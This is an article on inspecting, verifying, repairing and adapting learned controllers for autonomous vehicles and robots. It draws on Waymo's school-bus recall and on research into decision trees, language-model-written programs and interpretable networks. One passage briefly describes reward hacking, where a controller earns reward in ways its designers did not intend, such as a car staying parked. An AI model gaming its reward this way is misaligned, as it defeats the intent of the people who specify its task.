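# Inspecting, verifying, repairing and adapting learned controllers for safety-critical autonomous systems

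## What a learned controller is and why engineers want to open it and change it

A controller is the function that maps what a system senses to the action it takes. In a car, it turns camera images and radar readings into steering and braking. In an aircraft, it turns airspeed and altitude into movements of the control surfaces. Engineers long wrote controllers by hand, as equations and rules. A learned controller, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. It can produce controllers for scenes that nobody knows how to capture in rules, but nobody can tell by reading the weights what the car will do at the next junction. Where a wrong action can kill, an engineer who has to approve such a controller will want to look inside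 it, test it, prove what can be proved about it, and change it when it fails.

A Waymo recall shows how hard the last of these can be. On 10 December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the driving software of 3,067 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses while the red lights flashed or the stop arm was out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives Waymo's account of the cause. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a changed method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on. Waymo had not changed the older feature, which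 had not caused this problem before the new release.

Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour in October and had installed a correction in every affected car by 17 November, having started on 5 November, so the fix was already in place when Waymo issued the recall in December. The incidents continued, and a spokesman for the Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

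Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave near school buses and that it had received no citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). NHTSA has opened a query but has not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate or what caused the later incidents.

Public documents do not show which component was at fault in those later incidents, with one partial exception. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hit. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents,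 which has not yet determined the probable cause. The incident suggests that the same outward failure can have more than one cause. The citation counts also suggest this. In December Waymo attributed 12 citations, all dated before 15 November, to the behaviour it had diagnosed, while Austin alone had counted 20. If both counts are right, at least eight citations had another explanation or had not yet been explained.

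### The closed loop, and a car that is too close

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, give the standard formal picture. Time runs in steps. At step t the physical system is in a state s(t), which for a car includes its position and speed. The controller π picks an action, a(t) = π(s(t)). The physics, written f, then produces the next state, s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)), and the controller acts on that. Controller and physical system together form a closed loop, because each action changes the state that the controller sees next. (A real car has only sensor readings to go on, so it may also be wrong about the state it is in.)

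It follows that no one can judge an action on its own. Take a car closing on a slower car ahead, and let v be the closing speed, the difference between the two speeds. The slower car holds its speed, and the car behind can brake at a rate b. Braking brings the closing speed to zero after v/b seconds, and over that time it averages v/2, so the gap shrinks by

v/b × v/2 = v²/(2b).

With v at 20 metres per second and b at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 400/16 = 25 metres.

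Now suppose that the gap is 24 metres. The cars have not yet collided, but even with full braking from this moment, they will collide at a closing speed of 4 metres per second. The unsafe set contains the states that the system must never reach, here those in which the cars have collided. The losing set contains the states from which no available action can keep the system out of the unsafe set. In this example, which leaves out steering, the losing set includes every state with a gap below v²/(2b), such as a gap of 24 metres at the current closing speed.

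The mistake that causes the crash therefore comes some time before it. At this speed, a controller that makes ten decisions a second closes 2 metres per decision. If it brakes at 26 metres, it stops with a metre to spare. If it waits for one more decision, the gap is 24 metres and it can no longer avoid the collision. An engineer who studies only the last second before the collision will see the controller correctly braking as hard as it can, and will miss the earlier mistake.

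### How a controller learns

Engineers can train a controller from demonstrations. They record what skilled drivers saw and did, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its actions match the drivers' as closely as possible. The result depends heavily on what the recordings contain. Suppose they show drivers closing only at 5 and 10 metres per second and braking at the last safe moment, which the formula puts at about 1.6 and 6.3 metres. A learner that draws a straight line through those two points will match the recordings perfectly, but when it closes at 20 metres per second, it will brake at 15.6 metres instead of the 25 it needs.

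The closed loop makes this worse because errors accumulate. A controller that makes ten decisions a second and picks a wrong action once in 10,000 decisions has about a 6% chance of making a mistake in one minute, or 600 decisions. If it recovered immediately, it would average 0.06 bad decisions a minute. But skilled drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. If the first mistake puts the car in situations missing from the recordings and the controller never recovers, it makes bad decisions for the rest of the minute, which is half a minute on average. The expected number of bad decisions in that minute then rises to about 18.

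The other way to train a controller is reinforcement learning. The designers write a reward, a number that scores each step (say, a point for progress and a large penalty for a collision). The controller practises, usually in simulation, while an algorithm adjusts the weights towards whatever earns a higher total on average. Unlike demonstrations, practice shows the controller the consequences of its own errors. The difficulty is in writing a good reward. In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) name reward hacking among the problems of unconstrained maximising, in which the controller collects reward in ways the designers did not intend. For example, a car that is penalised for short gaps and earns too little for progress can get a high total by staying parked. They also name catastrophic forgetting,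 in which a controller that keeps learning loses an ability it had before.

### What a high average leaves out

Both methods optimise an average, which can hide rare disasters. In an invented example, controller A scores 1 point on an ordinary trip, but on one trip in 100,000 it causes a crash that scores −1,000. Its average is 0.99. Controller B never crashes, but it brakes a little early and scores 0.98 on every trip. Training that maximises the average will select A. The designers should raise the penalty for a crash, but the penalty affects training only if a crash happens during practice, and A has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 trips without one.

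Waymo reported a good overall safety record while its cars were repeatedly committing violations around stopped school buses. When a journalist asked about the school-bus investigation in December 2025, the company said its cars had five times fewer injury-related crashes than human drivers and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Meanwhile, Parker (2025), *Waymo has a school bus problem*, reported that the Austin schools were counting about 1.5 violations a week. Waymo's cars were then driving some two million miles a week across all their cities. Even if the other cities together had seen nine times as many violations as Austin, the total would be about one per 130,000 miles, too few to change an average much. But when NHTSA opened its first investigation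 in October 2025, it took the high mileage as a reason to think that other incidents like the one it had on video had probably already happened.

Human drivers pass school buses too, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before it decided on the recall. But one driver's lapse is weak evidence that the next driver will make the same mistake. The recalled cars all ran the same software, so Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, and any of them may make the same mistake in the circumstances that trigger it.

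### Finding the cause, fixing it, meeting a new rule

In October 2025, the engineers saw a rise in the number of school buses passed and first had to trace it to a particular feature reacting to particular predictions. A controller's inspectability is how far an engineer can find out from its internals what it will do and why. Before release, inspection requires computing time and engineers' paid time. An engineer can replay a scene a thousand times, change one thing in it, and watch what the controller does. After release, the first evidence of a problem tends to be an incident, and in this case the incidents happened beside buses that children were boarding or leaving.

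The next step is repair, which means changing the controller so that it meets the requirement it failed, ideally without altering what was already right. Avoiding such side effects is the hard part. Lu and colleagues describe a care robot that must reach a patient's bed soon after an alarm. It does so from almost everywhere in the home, but it is too slow from the kitchen. Engineers retrain it until it comes promptly from the kitchen, but it may then fail from the living room, because the same weights control its movement from both places. In the car-following example, training the network to brake sooner at 20 metres per second may also make it brake hard for no reason at 5, with traffic close behind. Modifiability is the extent to which an engineer can change one behaviour on purpose and predict what else will change. Repair cannot prevent a crash once the car is in the losing set. No controller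 would avoid the crash from a gap of 24 metres, so the remedy has to come earlier in the drive. A better controller would avoid it from 26 metres, so a failure there is worth repairing.

Timing matters for repair as well. Waymo finished correcting its cars eight weeks after 22 September, the date of the first event it traced to the defect. At two million miles a week, its fleet drove around 16 million miles in that time, many of them in cars with the fault. When engineers find a fault before release, nobody is exposed to it, and they can retest everything else without passengers waiting for the service to resume.

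Sometimes nothing is broken but the requirements change. Water or ice on the road may cut the braking rate b from 8 to 5, which increases the gap the car needs at a closing speed of 20 from 25 metres to 40. Somebody may also ask for a new rule. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils got on and off school buses, and Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Adapting a controller means making it meet such a constraint while keeping its other skills. Engineers who know of the constraint before release can include it in training and tests. After release, the quick answer is often to drive less. In the spring of 2026 Waymo found that its cars might slow for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop, and reported the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).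 NHTSA recorded that, while still developing a remedy, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars could run. This shrank the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work.

Not all of this can happen before release, because some conditions turn up only on real roads. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A company that owns its whole fleet can correct it quickly. The school-bus update reached every car in 12 days, and no owner had to visit a dealer. Quick updates make late repair tolerable, but they also make it easy to release further changes, and a routine software release triggered the school-bus problem.

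### Inside and outside, one piece or several

Interpretability and explainability can refer to two different activities, though many people use the words as synonyms. Interpretability means examining a controller's inner workings, while explainability means describing its behaviour from outside, usually by fitting an account to its inputs and outputs. For the car-following network, an outside account might be a short rule, "it brakes when the gap falls below 25 metres", that matches 99 of every 100 recorded decisions. That rule is useful to a passenger or an investigator, but it doesn't explain the hundredth decision, which may be the one that kills someone. An engineer who examines the network itself might find the numbers that represent closing speed and see that they stop rising above 15 metres per second because training seldom included faster speeds. She can then predict that the car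 will brake too late at 20 metres per second, before anyone has tested it at that speed. She may also be wrong, because the network could be getting the speed from somewhere else, but she can test her reading by changing those numbers and observing the braking.

How much of a controller engineers can read depends on how it was built. A monolithic controller is a single piece. In driving, it is typically an end-to-end controller, one network trained to turn sensor data directly into actions or a planned path. A modular controller consists of modules, parts that the rest of the system uses only through a fixed interface. In the example, one module could estimate the gap and the closing speed and pass those two numbers to another that decides when to brake. If the car brakes late even though both numbers were right, the fault is in the braking module, and the engineer can replace it and keep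 the other. A single network has no such interface to check. However, training can fit all the parts of a single network to one another, without losing information at an interface that someone limited to two numbers.

The case for modules is that they make a controller easier to inspect, verify and repair. The school-bus recall partly supports this, because Waymo could identify the feature that moved the cars and the change that triggered it, which would be much harder in one undivided network. However, the separation did not contain the fault. An interface fixes the form of what one module passes to another, but not how often a module concludes that the car is in a bus's way, which is what Waymo says changed in August 2025.

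## Choosing a form of controller that people can read

How easily people can inspect a controller depends largely on the kind of function engineers choose before training it. Some alternatives to a large neural network are simple enough, at least in principle, for a person to read, but they have drawbacks, which may include a lower score, longer training or a narrower range of tasks.

### A tree with three leaves

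A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which compares one input with a threshold. The answers lead to a leaf, which holds an action. The following tree could drive the car that is closing on a slower one:

- If the gap is more than 30 metres, hold speed.
- Otherwise, if the closing speed is more than 10 metres per second, brake fully, at 8 metres per second squared.
- Otherwise, brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared.

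Anyone can work out what this car will do in any state. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, it starts to brake fully when the gap is about 30 metres. Full braking would need only 25 metres to bring the closing speed to zero, but the third leaf switches the car to gentle braking once the closing speed falls to 10. By then the gap has shrunk by (20² − 10²)/(2 × 8) = 18.75 metres, to 11.25. Gentle braking from a closing speed of 10 needs 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres, so the car hits the one ahead at a closing speed of about 7 metres per second.

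An engineer can fix this by editing either of two thresholds. She could lower the speed threshold from 10 to 3, so that full braking lasts longer. The car then needs 26.7 metres in all. It closes 2 metres between decisions, so it starts braking with at least 28 metres left, which is enough. But she can see from the tree that the edit also affects every state with a gap of 30 metres or less and a closing speed between 3 and 10. A car closing at 5 would now brake with full force from 30 metres away, although it needs less than 2 metres.

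Her other option is to raise the gap threshold from 30 to 46. The car needs 18.75 + 25 = 43.75 metres and starts braking by 44. This edit affects only gaps between 30 and 46 metres, where a car that is closing slowly will now brake gently a little sooner. It is the better edit, and she can see that before running a single test. (Above a closing speed of 20 the edited tree fails too, so she also has to write down that limit.)

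Trees become large because they can only cut the inputs at fixed thresholds. Under full braking, a car closing at speed v needs a gap of v²/16, which is a curve that a tree has to approximate with steps. The tree needs 25 steps to brake fully at any closing speed up to 20, never too late and never more than a metre too early. Each step takes one leaf for braking and one for holding speed, so the tree has 50 leaves.

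### Copying a network, or training the tree itself

The older way to get a decision tree is to train it to imitate a neural network. Engineers train the network, record its actions in many states, and fit a tree to the recordings. Like any controller trained on demonstrations, the tree can drift into states that the recordings don't cover. A method called DAgger reduces this problem by running the tree as the controller and labeling each state it reaches with the action the network would have taken. Engineers then add these labeled states to the recordings and refit the tree.

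The choice between fitting a tree to a network's recordings and using DAgger can make a large difference. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft task in which a successful landing requires 200 points. The original network had 68,610 parameters and scored 298.5. A tree fitted to its recordings scored −285.5, even with 256 leaves, while a 32-leaf tree trained with DAgger scored 184.7. In a simulated figure-of-eight traffic circuit, however, a 16-leaf DAgger tree slightly outscored the network it copied, 1,114 to 1,104.

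Training a tree directly is harder, because the usual algorithms improve a controller through small changes. A small change to a threshold usually alters no action, so it doesn't show which way to move the threshold. Earlier researchers replaced each yes-or-no question with a probability, trained this soft tree, and then converted the probabilities back to yes-or-no answers. But the conversion produces a different controller from the one that was trained. In a lane-keeping task, Paleja and colleagues saw the score fall from 465 to about −43,500 after conversion.

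The Interpretable Continuous Control Trees method hardens the tree's questions during training, so engineers deploy the same tree they trained. If a question comes out at 95% for the left branch, the controller takes the left branch outright. The training algorithm uses the slope of the soft version only to calculate how to adjust the thresholds. Each leaf holds a short formula, which gives smoother control than a fixed action. In one Lunar Lander tree, if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above zero, the main engine's setting is 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2.

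Shortening the formulas lowered the tree's score. With eight leaves and all eight inputs in every formula, the tree scored 300.5, as good as the network. With two inputs per formula it scored 258, and with one it scored 190, just short of a successful landing. Paleja and colleagues also report that their trees beat networks by 33% in a task with several lanes of traffic, but that figure compares the best tree with the average of three networks, one of which was very small and did badly. The best tree beat the best network by about 3%.

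A readable controller can still drive badly. In ten test drives on a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan, a four-leaf tree with one input per formula made 30 unsafe lane changes, while one with two inputs per formula made none.

### Programs, and the language models that write them

A program can directly express the curve that the tree has to approximate. "Brake fully if the gap is less than v²/(2b) + 3" is one line, and for a wet road the engineer changes b from 8 to 5. Such programs used to be hard to find automatically, because small changes to code rarely make small changes to behaviour. Since 2025, several groups have used language models to write them.

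In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a list of the objects on the screen in six Atari games, with their positions and velocities. The model wrote a controller in Python and revised it using records of how the controller had played, for up to 20 games. One early controller for Pong moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle kept arriving late. The model changed the target to the ball's predicted height five time steps later and cut the permitted error from 8 pixels to 4. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game. An engineer can read that edit, see why it should work and reverse it if it doesn't.

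Of the 360 games, 72% scored below the best controller found so far in the same run, and 28% scored more than a quarter lower than the game before. Every revision was valid code and ran without crashing, but many played worse, so the researchers kept the best version instead of the last. This is a warning about modifiability, because the language model's changes often made the controller worse even though it had the whole program and a record of its play to work from.

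For simulated robots, which need a continuous force at each joint, the language model writes only part of the controller. It chooses readable quantities, such as posture, forward motion and a timing signal, and a random search fits the table of weights that turns them into forces. An engineer can see which quantities the controller uses, but must study the weights to learn how it combines them. The scores are also an unreliable measure of forward movement, because the task awards points for every time step on which the robot has not fallen over. The humanoid robot's controller earned 473 points while typically ending up 0.44 metres behind where it started.

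Separating a controller's structure from its numerical constants helps when conditions change. Ahmed and colleagues altered the physics of the game Flappy Bird and refitted only the constants in controllers that failed. This restored full survival in three of five failing cases. It did not help when they reversed gravity, which required a different program.

The strongest results so far come from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*. They had OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra, read the simulator's source code before writing the controller. Its programs beat standard reinforcement learning methods that learn without a model of the environment on 15 of 16 tasks. In one maze task, the agent needed 1,789 steps of practice, compared with 400,000 for the best learning method. The programs use concrete rules. For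 example, in a combat game, one type of unit retreats when the nearest enemy of a certain kind comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the unit has just attacked.

The programs did worse where control has to be precise. When the agent had only recorded data, its programs averaged 60 points on simulated walking and running, against 81 for the best learning method, and 17 against 35 on tasks with a robot hand. In one of the running tasks, instead of rules, the agent wrote a program that compares the current state with recorded ones and blends their actions, a method called kernel regression. The program's behaviour depends on stored numbers, so an engineer would find it about as hard to read as a network. The approach also requires the environment's source code, which exists for a simulator but not for a real road.

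Smaller studies also support this. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), a language model and an evolutionary search produced a 59-line program that landed the lunar craft in 70% of attempts. A network trained with PPO, a common algorithm, landed it in 60% but had a higher average score. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) reports scores comparable to PPO's on two standard tasks. Its model also used images of the controller's behaviour to find failures.

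On real robots, the readable program is often a thin layer on top of other software. *CaP-X* (2026) points out that most robot programs written by language models call human-designed functions that already contain much of the solution. *HuGo* (2026) does not use a library of such functions. Its language model writes code that decides where a humanoid robot should stand and reach, but a separate low-level policy carries out those commands. An engineer who reads the code can see the decision to reach for a box but will learn little about why the robot fell on the way to it.

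### Nineteen neurons behind a camera

Neural circuit policies keep the neural network but make part of it very small. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) trained a network on recordings of human driving to steer a car from camera images. The part that decides the steering has 19 neurons, 32 input features and 253 connections, called synapses. Connecting every feature and every neuron to all 19 neurons would require 969 synapses.

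At this size an engineer can plot the activity of all 19 neurons during a drive and look for one that, say, becomes active in left-hand bends. She could then weaken one of its synapses and see how the steering changes. The result is harder to predict than with a tree, because each neuron has about 13 incoming connections on average and a change in one neuron can spread to others.

Lechner and colleagues report that the system generalised better and was more robust than black-box networks orders of magnitude larger. This is evidence that a small decision-making part need not make a car fragile. But robustness depends on the whole chain from camera to steering wheel, so we can attribute the difference to the 19 neurons only to the extent that the rest of the chain was the same in the systems compared. The task was also narrow, since the network steered the car but did not plan a route or handle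 all the other parts of driving.

The main objection is that engineers can inspect how the small network makes decisions but not the perception it relies on. A convolutional network, the standard kind of network for images, computes the 32 features from the camera picture, and it is as opaque as any other. If the car swerves because of a shadow, an engineer can trace the swerve through the 19 neurons to a high value of feature 12, but she cannot tell from the small network that feature 12 had responded to a shadow.

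Later designs have kept this arrangement. *Multi-Abstractive Neural Controller* (Li, Gilitschenski and colleagues), which shares an author with the work on neural circuit policies, replaces the small network with a learned automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The automaton's state sets how forcefully the car follows its target. In one example, when the car drifts too near the edge of the road, the automaton shifts to other states, and the car slows and steers less. The engineer can watch these changes alongside a map of the image regions that mattered. A convolutional network still supplies the inputs, but here it works from a drawn overhead view in which colours mark the road and the other vehicles. In the tests, these vehicles replayed recorded paths and did not react to the car.

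Decision trees can also be hard to interpret when their inputs have no clear meaning. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) copied game-playing networks into decision trees whose 16 inputs come from a convolutional network that processes the screen image. A person can follow every branch of such a tree and still not know whether an input stands for a ghost, a wall or some mixture of the two. The car-following tree is readable largely because inputs such as "gap" and "closing speed" are physical quantities that people already understand.

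### A controller made of lookup tables

*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2026; first released in December 2025) describes a controller with no weights. The controller consists of lookup tables that each map binary inputs to one binary output, so it is exactly a Boolean circuit.

The controller first converts each sensor reading into ones and zeros with a thermometer encoding, which compares the reading with a rising series of thresholds and writes a 1 for each threshold the reading reaches and a 0 for the rest. With thresholds at 5, 10 and 15 metres per second, a closing speed of 12 becomes 110 and a closing speed of 17 becomes 111. With thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 metres, a gap of 24 becomes 110. The real controllers use 63 thresholds per input.

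A table with six inputs takes six of these bits and stores one output bit for each of their 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. If the six inputs are the three bits for closing speed and the three for the gap, the state above with a closing speed of 17 gives the pattern 111110. This is binary for 62, so the table outputs the bit stored at position 62. An engineer can check such a table by hand. She can skip 48 of the 64 entries, because a thermometer with three thresholds produces only four patterns, and two thermometers together produce only 16.

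The standard controller has two layers of about 1,024 tables each. The second layer reads bits from the first, and the controller turns the share of ones in the second layer's output into an action, such as a force at a joint. Training adjusts both the stored bits and the choice of which bits each table reads. A table has no gradient, so the algorithm estimates one from what the table would output for other input patterns. As with the directly trained trees, no hardening step follows, so the deployed circuit behaves as it did during training.

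Kresse and Lampert tested it on five simulated robots that learn to walk or run, comparing it with ordinary networks and with networks whose numbers they had cut to two or three bits. Each figure is the median score of ten trained controllers.

| Robot | Ordinary network | Two- or three-bit network | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 4,700 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 10,500 | 7,500 |
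| Hopper | 2,800 | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

Unlike the programs, the tables lose no performance on four of the five tasks. Ahmed and colleagues' program for HalfCheetah scored about 4,000 and their program for Humanoid under 500, although the two groups may not have used identical set-ups. The tables do lose performance on HalfCheetah, where the robot still runs, but more slowly. Its score kept rising as Kresse and Lampert added tables, and passed 10,300 with 16,384 per layer and finer thresholds. That roughly matches the two- or three-bit network, but there are 16 times as many tables to read.

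The results also depend on the training algorithm. The table above shows results for SAC. With two other algorithms, the lookup tables sometimes did better than ordinary networks and sometimes worse. Training also takes up to three times longer for most robots, and almost eight times longer for the largest Humanoid controller timed, but the finished circuit chooses an action in two or three clock cycles on a 100-megahertz chip.

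An engineer can tell from the wiring alone which inputs cannot affect the robot. An ordinary network seldom allows this. The Humanoid controllers connect to an average of only 275 of their 376 inputs, so the other 101 have no effect. However, a connection does not prove that an input matters much. Smaller controllers with far fewer connections often scored about as well, so many connections probably contribute little.

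An engineer can edit a table precisely, but a single edit usually has too little effect to matter. Flipping the bit at position 62 changes that table's output only when the closing speed is 15 or more and the gap is between 20 and 30 metres. About a thousand tables contribute to the action, and the two layers together store about 131,000 bits. To make the car brake noticeably earlier, the engineer would have to find many bits to flip, or add a small circuit that overrides the rest in chosen states.

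### Whether small means readable

The standard controller of lookup tables shows that people may be unable to understand a whole controller even when each part is simple. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, draw on a distinction between working out one action and reading the whole controller. In a balanced tree with 256 leaves, working out one action takes eight comparisons and reading the whole tree takes 255. Someone who gets one comparison in a hundred wrong would work out a single action correctly 92% of the time, but would have only an 8% chance of reading the whole tree without an error.

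Kohler and colleagues copied trained networks into about 40,000 simpler controllers, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, and rewrote the ones they compared in plain Python. They used computing time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and file size for the effort of reading the whole controller. Trees took less computing time than networks, but a small network could have a smaller file than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No form had the best balance of readability and score on every task. A small network did best on Lunar Lander and a tree did best on Pong. None of the simple controllers reached the target score on Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs.

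These are measurements of computers, and Kohler and colleagues support them with older studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. Those studies used classifiers, which sort cases one at a time, so people had no closed loop to follow.

Paleja and colleagues showed 34 participants driving controllers in the form of a tree, the same tree written out as paragraphs, and a neural network, and asked them to work out the acceleration and lane change for given inputs. People were more accurate and much faster with the tree than with the network. They did about as well with the written version as with the drawn tree. Practice didn't help, and accuracy was highest on the first attempt, perhaps because people got tired or because the first questions were easier.

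This is good evidence that people can calculate a small tree's output, but weak evidence that they can approve a controller, because nobody had to find a fault, predict a whole drive or say what an edit would change. Qian and colleagues likewise asked people to infer single actions from a readable copy, and to rate how far they trusted video clips of it playing. Trust ratings are a poor substitute for a debugging test, because people may trust a controller whose fault they have missed.

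These studies also do not establish how large a controller can get before people can no longer understand it. Kohler and colleagues varied the size but did not test people. Paleja and colleagues tested people without looking for that limit, though they say that larger trees may be hard for end users and that the relationship between a tree's depth and its readability is unclear. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, judge that trees extracted from networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably, and propose cutting branches after training. An engineer who wants a limit for her own team would have to measure it, by planting known faults in trees of increasing size and counting how many her colleagues find.

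She should include small trees in that test. If the questions were about single actions, anyone who can compare two numbers would answer them all correctly for the three-leaf tree with the 30-metre threshold. But they would find the crash only by following the car from the second leaf into the third.

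## Inspecting a neural network controller from the inside

Most neural network controllers are too large for a person to follow step by step, unlike the three-leaf tree. But an engineer can still test a hypothesis about what some part of the network computes by finding that part, changing it while the controller is running, and watching what the physical system does.

Suppose a car-following network brakes fully once the gap falls below v²/16 metres, where v is the closing speed in metres per second, and an engineer finds a number h inside the network that rises in step with v. To test whether the braking depends on h, she lets the car close at 10 metres per second, where it normally brakes at 6.25 metres, and sets h to the value it has at 15 metres per second. If the car now brakes at about 14 metres, the network takes its speed from h. If it still brakes at 6.25 metres, the network takes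 the speed from somewhere else, even though h tracks it. She should also change an unrelated number by a similar amount, because a large enough change anywhere might disrupt the braking.

She has to watch the whole drive. With h frozen at 15, the car keeps braking after it has matched the speed of the car ahead, and by the time the gap is back to 14 metres, it is falling behind at 10 metres per second. Freezing h caused this, so it isn't evidence of how the unmodified network drives. A fairer test would multiply h by 1.5 at every step, so that h still falls as the car slows.

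### Small networks whose parts have separate jobs

This procedure works best when each part of the network has one job. In 2023, Wang, Xiao and colleagues, in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, proposed ways to measure how close a trained network comes to that. For each neuron, they fit a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the physical state, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. Each path through the tree then describes one situation. They compute three scores:

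- Variance is how much a neuron's activity varies within one situation.
- The mutual information gap is how much more the most informative neuron reveals about a situation than the second most informative one.
- Modularity is how far each neuron carries information about one situation only.

Neural circuit policies, the very small networks from the previous section, had the largest gap. They scored 0.37 on simple control tasks, compared with 0.30 for an ordinary network, and 0.22 compared with 0.18 on simulated walking and running. In one running robot, a single neuron was most active when the robot was about to lose its gait, for example by flipping forward, so an engineer could use that neuron as an alarm.

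Wang and colleagues also checked whether better scores went with shorter explanations, since an earlier study had linked explanation length to how quickly people respond. Better gap scores did go with shorter explanations, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.5, but better modularity scores did so only weakly, if at all, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.18. A high modularity score on its own is therefore weak evidence that people will find a network easier to explain.

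Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, looked for groups of neurons instead of single ones, and changed the training so that such groups would form. They assign every neuron a position on a plane, with the layers one unit apart, and penalise long connections:

penalty = λ × Σ log((d − 0.95) × |w| + 1)

Here w is the weight of a connection, d is its length, which runs from 1 to about 1.41, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 1 adds 0.05 to the penalty on the shortest connection and 0.38 on the longest. The logarithm penalizes one strong connection less than two weak ones with the same total weight. During training, the algorithm swaps the positions of neurons within a layer whenever this lowers the penalty, so that important connections can become short. Afterwards it removes the weakest connections and trains the network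 a little longer without the penalty.

To measure how separate a group is, Soligo and colleagues divide the total weight of the connections inside it by the total weight of all its connections, inside and out:

isolation = W_int / (W_int + W_ext)

A group with a weight of 9 inside and 1 leading elsewhere has an isolation of 0.9.

They find the groups with an extended version of the Louvain algorithm, which looks for sets of nodes with more connections among themselves than chance would produce. On a neural network, the standard algorithm tends to split groups, because connections run only between neighbouring layers and each input feeds many neurons. The extended version leaves out the inputs at first, then adds each one to the group it connects to most strongly. It then merges neighbouring groups as long as this raises the sum of their average isolation and their agreement with a second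 grouping based on which neurons are active at the same time. With a strong penalty, the groups it found had an average isolation of about 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the standard algorithm.

The three tasks were small. In the first, the controller had to reach the correct one of two keys on a 4 × 4 grid. In the second, it had to reach a goal on the same grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third was a three-dimensional version of the second. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and in all three tasks the neurons split into one group for each axis of movement.

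Soligo and colleagues tested this reading by disabling one group at a time, replacing all its weights with −50, and running 10,000 episodes. These are the results for a network trained on the three-dimensional task, with the share of moves along each axis:

| Disabled group | Up/down | Left/right | Forward/back | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 43% | 36% | 77% |
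| First | 41% | 53% | 6% | 40% |
| Second | 23% | 6% | 71% | 45% |
| Third | 6% | 23% | 71% | 53% |

Each group matters most for one axis. This separation was less clear in a network trained with a weaker penalty on the key task, where disabling one group cut up/down moves by about 90% but disabling the other cut left/right moves by less than half.

It is less clear that the remaining groups still decide well. Soligo and colleagues infer that they do because the share of actions that end in failure did not rise in the obstacle tasks. But in the figures for the first group, the average episode grew from under 3 steps to about 25, which spread each failure over many more actions, and the share of episodes that failed rose from 23% to 60%. Weights of −50 are also far outside the range of the network's weights during training, and Soligo and colleagues suggest that changing activations may give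 better insights.

At the point where the groups emerged, the controllers lost 11.4% of their return (the share of episodes that succeed) in the flat obstacle task, 12.5% in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% in the key task. They also had at least about 90% fewer weights, which makes them easier to read. But as the penalty grew, the obstacle networks relied more on the goal position and less on the obstacles, until they used only the goal position. Raising the penalty to get a simpler diagram can therefore produce a controller that ignores obstacles.

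The same training exposed a flaw in a controller for the game Pong. The simplified network kept strong connections to the position of the opponent's paddle. In training, the opponent always follows the ball, so its paddle is a good clue to where the ball is, but that clue would be useless against a different opponent. Soligo and colleagues removed this input and retrained, and the new controllers could still win every game. Other researchers had already reported the flaw, but this example includes every step from inspecting a diagram to finding the cause and correcting it.

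### Sparse autoencoders and steering in large robot models

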